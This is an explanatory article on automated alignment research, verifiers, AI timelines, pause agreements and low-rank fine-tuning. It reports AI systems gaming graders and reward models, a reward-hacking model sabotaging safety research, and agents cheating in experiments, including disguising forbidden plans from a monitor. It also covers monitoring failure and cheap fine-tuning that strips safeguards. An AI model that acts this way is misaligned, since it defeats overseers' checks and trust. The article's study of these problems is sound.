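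With the largest GPT-3 model, adding a verifier raised the share of problems solved from about 33% to 55%. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. A small verifier could even improve a much larger generator, which gives some hope that weak supervisors can oversee strong systems. However, Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on crude cues instead of checking the reasoning closely. As with overoptimization of a reward model, accuracy began to fall when the generator wrote more than about 400 solutions per problem, because the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

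A correct final answer can also hide bad reasoning, since two mistakes may cancel out. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues including Leike, Schulman and Cobbe, compared grading the final answer with grading every step. Contractors labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder competition-style problems. The step-grading model estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution, so a ten-step solution whose steps were each 95% likely to be right would score about 60%.

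Each grader then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The step grader picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the final-answer grader 72.4%. Taking the most common answer was correct 69.6% of the time. Because the two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with matched data, using a large step grader in place of the contractors. Grading steps again gave better results than grading final answers.

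These results support the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one, but the setting was favourable because the problems had known answers and contractors could follow each step. Step grading has also proved hard to use in RL. In its 2025 account of training the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because the policy learned to exploit them.

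If a generator learns to fool a fixed verifier, one remedy is to keep training both. Schulman discussed training generators and verifiers together in a 2025 interview with the coding company Cursor, according to daily.dev, whose short summary does not give his view. OpenAI researchers tested a version of this in the 2024 paper *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a strong model to write either correct solutions or persuasive wrong ones, and repeatedly retrained a small verifier to tell them apart. The correct solutions became easier for people to check. When the researchers instead rewarded the model only for correct answers, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as they had before that training. However, the solutions that were easier to check were less often correct, so developers who want AI work that people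 can follow may have to accept weaker performance.

### Objections to the plan

Critics in the forum debates over the plan doubted that a company could build an assistant that was good at alignment research without also being useful for making AI more powerful. Leike had conceded much of this in a March 2022 essay, *An MVP for alignment*. He wrote that day-to-day empirical alignment work resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so by the time a model could contribute much to alignment, companies might already be automating the rest of the field. In that case, using it for alignment would not change the overall pace. The critics answered that this gave no reason to expect alignment to be finished in time. They argued that OpenAI would need either a large lead over its rivals or a form of alignment that required few extra resources, and in both cases the discipline to hold back.

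They also questioned whether a narrow assistant would be enough. Alignment research requires understanding human goals, doing advanced engineering and anticipating how a clever system might get around its constraints. An assistant that can do all of this is close to an AGI, and systems smarter than people may arrive soon after it.

Another objection concerns inner alignment, or whether a model acquires the goals its training was meant to teach. A model with other goals might behave well while people are watching, and feedback on its outputs would not reveal the difference. The plan does not explain how to detect such a model. One OpenAI employee, who was not speaking for the company, suggested that researchers might not need to solve the problem at the start, because they could use limited systems that were not fully aligned to help solve it before building anything much stronger. The employee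 was unsure that this would work in the worst case.

That reply assumes that an imperfectly aligned assistant will still do honest work. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking gives some reason to doubt this. The model that had learned to cheat sometimes also tried to sabotage safety research, which the researchers noticed because they were testing for it.

The critics' doubts about evaluation are the hardest to answer. Specialists disagree about which alignment research has been useful, so it is unclear who would judge the AI's contributions. Leike argued in a December 2022 essay that evaluation is easier than production in most areas of life. Reviewing a paper takes far less effort than writing one, and people can compare phones they could never build. But a flaw in an alignment method, unlike the faults that usually show up when someone uses a phone, may stay hidden until a dangerous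 system is relying on the method. Leike agreed that progress in conceptual work was hard to judge, and preferred to learn by testing ideas on real systems. The critics thought this approach avoided the failures that worried them most, which nobody could safely observe by trial and error.

### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic, where Leike had moved, could test the last stage of the plan. In April it reported that Claude agents had worked on a small version of the problem of supervising a smarter system. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the aim is for the stronger model to learn the task without also learning the weak model's mistakes. Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.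 Two researchers spent seven days on four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and power seeking, and for each one, a small open model that exhibited it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The agents could not train the small model on their own answers or on those of any stronger model.

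Each failure had between three and five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean, across those benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would give 60%, and making no improvement on just one benchmark would give zero. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the ideas of six researchers averaged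 20%. The best human idea did much better than that average, and Anthropic put the agents' lead over it at 20%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best favours lucky ones. A more telling comparison came from 30 further runs, in which agents that began with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The experiment therefore found no detectable benefit from expert guidance at the start of this kind of work.

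The agents' improvements mostly carried over to new settings. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise.

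The full report supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's statement that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. With the fixes, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because their check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In the experiment closest to the 2022 plan, one Claude model tried to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 received an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training, and had to reduce all ten failures at once. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 training datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet was optimising the Petri score itself, whereas the main experiments had used that score as an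 independent test. The result shows that a model can quickly find data that improves a stronger model's audit score, but it is weaker evidence that the stronger model is nearly as well aligned as the released one.

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are general-purpose models, so neither experiment tested the hope that a narrow system would be enough. Some evidence supports the plan's claim that such work doesn't need unrestricted internet access. Chen and colleagues cut off the agents' access in one run on sycophancy and detected no loss, though the agents could still consult a survey of the literature.

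### Research without a score

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can measure, so their experiment did not test whether people can evaluate AI research. People had already made the difficult judgments when they decided what counted as deception or sycophancy and checked that the benchmarks measured it. The agents then mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published approach, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

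In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research, the study of what alignment should mean and how to tell whether a system is aligned. He thinks AI agents will soon run many experiments on their own, and he sees little need to speed this up, because the skills required are largely those needed to automate AI research in general. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal that a new idea is progress.

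This makes the agents' success less reassuring than it looks. Cotton-Barratt argues that if people understand how to train an aligned system better than they can measure alignment, optimising the best available measure could produce a worse system than following their judgment. Agents that try 150 methods against a score are optimising in this way. The unseen benchmarks and Petri audits are a sensible defence, but they cannot help with a failure nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an agent has worked for days, which would make experiments slow. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, as the plan's critics feared.

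### Monitoring the AI researchers

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Usually an agent retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts an agent copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

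Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor, so the two may have shared blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

Schulman has treated monitoring as one protection among several. He told Patel in 2024 that he would want "defense in depth" for a highly capable system. The model itself should be well behaved and very hard to misuse, and there should be "something watching over the deployed AIs" to catch unexpected trouble. He didn't say whether an AI would do this monitoring.

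Schulman also didn't mention the 2022 plan in that interview, even when Patel asked what AI companies would be waiting for if they agreed to pause. He said he didn't have a good answer, then added that companies could deploy very capable systems once they had solved the technical problems of alignment well enough, but he didn't say that AI would do that work.

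## AGI timelines, agreements to slow down, and who should shape AI

In May 2024, Patel asked Schulman what OpenAI would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, arrived within about a year. His questions about a pause came from this scenario. The interview's title mentions a plan for "2027 AGI", but Schulman never named that year.

### What Schulman forecast in 2024

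Schulman told Patel that he didn't expect AGI the next year, then added that it "could be two or three years instead". He was adjusting the scenario more than making a prediction, though he agreed it would be reasonable to plan for AGI arriving very soon. At the end, Patel asked for Schulman's median estimate of when AI would replace him at his job. Schulman said "Maybe five years," which would be around 2029.

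At the time, a model used for programming would typically suggest how to write a single function. Schulman thought that within one or two years, a model might take high-level instructions for a whole coding project, write the files, test them and revise its work. He expected much of the gain to come from training on longer tasks, because most training data covered one step at a time. He also expected stronger models to need fewer examples to learn how to recover from a mistake.

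This forecast was about right. In March 2025 the independent evaluator METR estimated that the best public model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour. Schulman was using the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code by the time of his 2025 interview with Cursor, according to daily.dev. Over the next year, AI became able to do much larger projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check.

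Schulman did not expect the ability to do longer projects to be enough for AGI. He thought models might still lack human experts' taste and ability to deal with ambiguity, although he couldn't say exactly what would stop a model from being a fully functional colleague. A gap of this kind remained in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes attempts to measure it, including a real café and shop where AI managers have to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork, which models still struggle to do.

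### The September 2026 panel

Patel interviewed Schulman again in September 2026, along with Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open-source models, and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, an AI infrastructure company. He asked them what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036.

Schulman said models have weak judgment and are poor at checking their own work. He told Patel that each new model catches up with people in some areas and users announce that AGI has arrived, but after a month or so the model "starts to feel dumb". He found it hard to predict how many times this would happen. For now, a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive, because other parts of the work limit the researcher's output.

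If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, a model that does it instantly only doubles the researcher's output. AI would have to do 90% of the work to multiply output by ten, and 99% to multiply it by 100.

Schulman was explaining why progress might disappoint, and his own forecasts were fairly short. Zhang Yaqi, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on the panel, gives the three researchers' closing estimates, in years from September 2026:

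| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remote worker that can carry out complex projects lasting a month | About 1, but good only at some things | 3 | About 1 with good software interfaces, 2 through a web browser |
| AI researchers ten times as productive | 2 | 2 | 5–10 |
| AI better than top experts at all intellectual work done on a computer | 3–4 | About 5 | 5–10 |

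Schulman's last estimate falls between late 2029 and late 2030, close to the date he gave in 2024 for AI doing his job. The two milestones differ. He considers AI research relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics, so an AI could replace him before it surpassed experts in every other field. Even so, his dates seem to have moved little in two years.

Patel's timeline changed much more. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. Part of his evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published eight days earlier. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably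 came from AI helping with the research. That is a large effect, but it is compatible with Schulman's view that bottlenecks were still preventing explosive growth.

### Slowing down

In the 2024 scenario, Schulman said that OpenAI might slow training and deployment until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. It might decide not to train an even smarter version, or isolate the system during training and limit how widely people could use it. Patel objected that other companies would soon have similar systems. Schulman agreed that the companies would need common limits, because otherwise each would be tempted to compromise on safety to stay ahead. They could pause training or deployment, or avoid types of training that seemed especially risky. He thought such an agreement was possible because few organisations can afford to train the largest models, but he wasn't sure how they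 could sustain it for long.

Schulman had no good answer to what companies would be waiting for if they paused, and he hoped to avoid that situation altogether. He preferred that companies keep releasing systems slightly better than the last, check that safety improved along with capability, and slow down if things began to look "a little bit scary". In his view, a long pause followed by a big release would let untested capability build up.

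Small steps would give companies more warning, but they would still need an agreement, because a company that saw something frightening and slowed down alone would face the race Schulman had just described. Small steps also wouldn't help if a model's abilities jumped suddenly. For that case, he suggested simulated deployments that were much more likely to fail than the real one.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, reviewed these answers just after OpenAI put Schulman in charge of its work on aligning future systems. Mowshowitz was impressed that Schulman admitted what he didn't know, and said he himself had never heard anyone give a good plan for the scenario. But he thought Schulman proposed far too little slowing down. He argued that Schulman was relying on gradual progress and had not thought enough about many of his assumptions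 failing at once when an AI became capable enough to be dangerous. To Mowshowitz, Schulman also didn't seem to appreciate that an AI able to do his job could do AI research, at which point progress might stop being gradual.

Schulman had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists him as a co-founder of OpenAI. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) printed the full one-sentence statement, which calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war but proposes no specific measures.

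In July 2026 he signed a more practical statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories, all employees of AI companies, warn that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development.

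The signatories want the option of a pause in case they need it. They are not asking for one now, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

Schulman commented that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A lab that privately favours limits may keep quiet if it thinks its rivals would refuse them, but it is less likely to do so if it can see that their senior staff have signed. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms "voluntarily, even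 before the USG [US government] gets involved".

Labs could start on this sooner than governments could negotiate a treaty, but a voluntary scheme binds only the companies that join it. The statement also gives part of the answer Schulman lacked in 2024. Its signatories want time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They don't say how to tell when enough has been done, or how one lab could check that another was keeping to a limit. Leo Gao, who had worked with Schulman on overoptimization, went further in his own comment, describing a "deadly race" and saying that survival required coordinating to slow it down.

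### From the Model Spec to many models

Even if labs agreed on how fast to develop AI, they would still have to decide whose wishes it should follow. In the 2024 interview, Schulman described OpenAI's approach, which the company was about to release as the Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. It covers the interests of four groups: the person using the model, the developer whose app runs on it, OpenAI and the rest of humanity. A shop's chatbot, for example, has to serve both the customer and the shop without creating legal trouble for OpenAI, and some requests could harm people unconnected to any of them.

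Schulman didn't rank the groups, and said the model itself might one day be added to the list. As a rough rule, he wanted models to follow instructions and be "an extension of people's will", without being paternalistic or pushing OpenAI's opinions. OpenAI would block some uses that impinged on other people's happiness or way of life. The document works through difficult examples because he wanted it to be more than "a bunch of nice sounding principles".

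OpenAI's models also learned from contractors who compared the models' answers. Schulman described the contractors as an international group. Those labelling science and technical work were more likely to live in India or other lower- and middle-income countries, while those working on English writing were more often in the United States. He guessed that a fairly long document could teach a model most of what a large set of these comparisons does. He said large models already understand many moral outlooks, so the document mainly has to specify one. Who should write it remains an open question. He also warned that more important uses might need a very different approach from the RLHF of the time.

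By 2026 he described choosing the right goal as the first part of alignment. Zhang reports that he expected people to keep this task even if AI did all the technical work. He also worried that models were becoming too alike. He said that RL makes them reuse the same themes and character names in stories, and that open-weight models all write like Anthropic's Claude because so many of them train on its outputs.

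His company, Thinking Machines, made a broader case against uniformity in a 2026 essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The essay has no named author, so it is evidence of the company's position and only indirectly of Schulman's. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because useful knowledge is local, constantly changing and often hard to put into words. A chef developing a recipe, for example, knows things that no central database contains. AI can excel at chess and mathematics without such knowledge because, unlike most work, they have fixed goals and rules that are open to everyone.

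The essay extends this argument to values. If a few companies decide which values AI has, whoever takes control of those companies gains enormous power. Each lab also uses its current model to produce training data and rewards for the next one, so the model's character carries over, and all of the lab's customers get a model with the same character. Thinking Machines argues that a single alignment specification suppresses diversity, and that many models, shaped by their owners, should compete and learn from one another.

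It also wants owners to be able to change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It argues that prompts change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. If a company let prompts change a central model's core behaviour, attackers could use prompts to change it too. The argument suits a company that sells customisation, and it openly acknowledges that it benefits when customers make use of what sets them apart.

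### Tinker and low-rank fine-tuning

Its products include Tinker, which daily.dev describes as a low-level service for machine-learning researchers who want to run their own post-training without managing the hardware. The company also trains its own models, called Inkling, so that people have strong models to shape.

Retraining a large model for every customer would be expensive if each one needed a complete copy. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. Apart from a scaling factor, the new weights are

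W′ = W + BA

where W is one of the model's large grids of numbers, and B and A are two thin ones. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is called the rank. At rank 32, B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. At rank 1 they contain only 8,192. A server can therefore keep one copy of the original model and give each customer a separate addition.

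In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines tested how much this saving reduces performance. When they trained models on example answers, LoRA did as well as full retraining on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when there was more to learn than its added weights could hold. It worked best when applied to every layer of the network, and it needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full retraining did. In RL on maths problems, LoRA matched full retraining even at rank 1.

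They explained the RL result by how little information the reward contains. A model can learn something from every token of an example answer. If the RL reward only marks an answer right or wrong, each attempt provides at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the total is at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 addition to a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million adjustable numbers, which is plenty to store that much information.

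O'Neill said on the 2026 panel that RL changes the weights very little, so a model keeps its general abilities but gains little new knowledge. Training on examples adds more, but after hundreds of small updates the model starts to forget what it knew before. Cheap RL is therefore better suited to changing how a model behaves than to teaching it a chef's know-how. Tinker also requires expertise that few restaurants have.

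### The risk of misuse

Cheap retraining can also be used to make models harmful. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Thinking Machines accepts that anyone who can shape a model deeply can also "shape it for ill". It promises research on safer models that people can still own, but its essay doesn't explain how these would work.

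A company that retrains models for customers on its own computers can refuse a job or cut off a customer, but it loses that control when the customer can run the retrained model elsewhere. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI takes responsibility for refusing requests that would harm outsiders. If owners choose their models' values, someone else has to protect those outsiders, and competition between models won't protect them if one harmful model can cause serious damage.

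Wider access to training also complicates the agreement Schulman described in 2024. He thought it was feasible because so few organisations could train the largest models, and one limit he suggested was avoiding risky types of training. Tinker doesn't make pre-training affordable, but it lets many more people run RL on capable models, and an agreement between the largest labs would not cover them.
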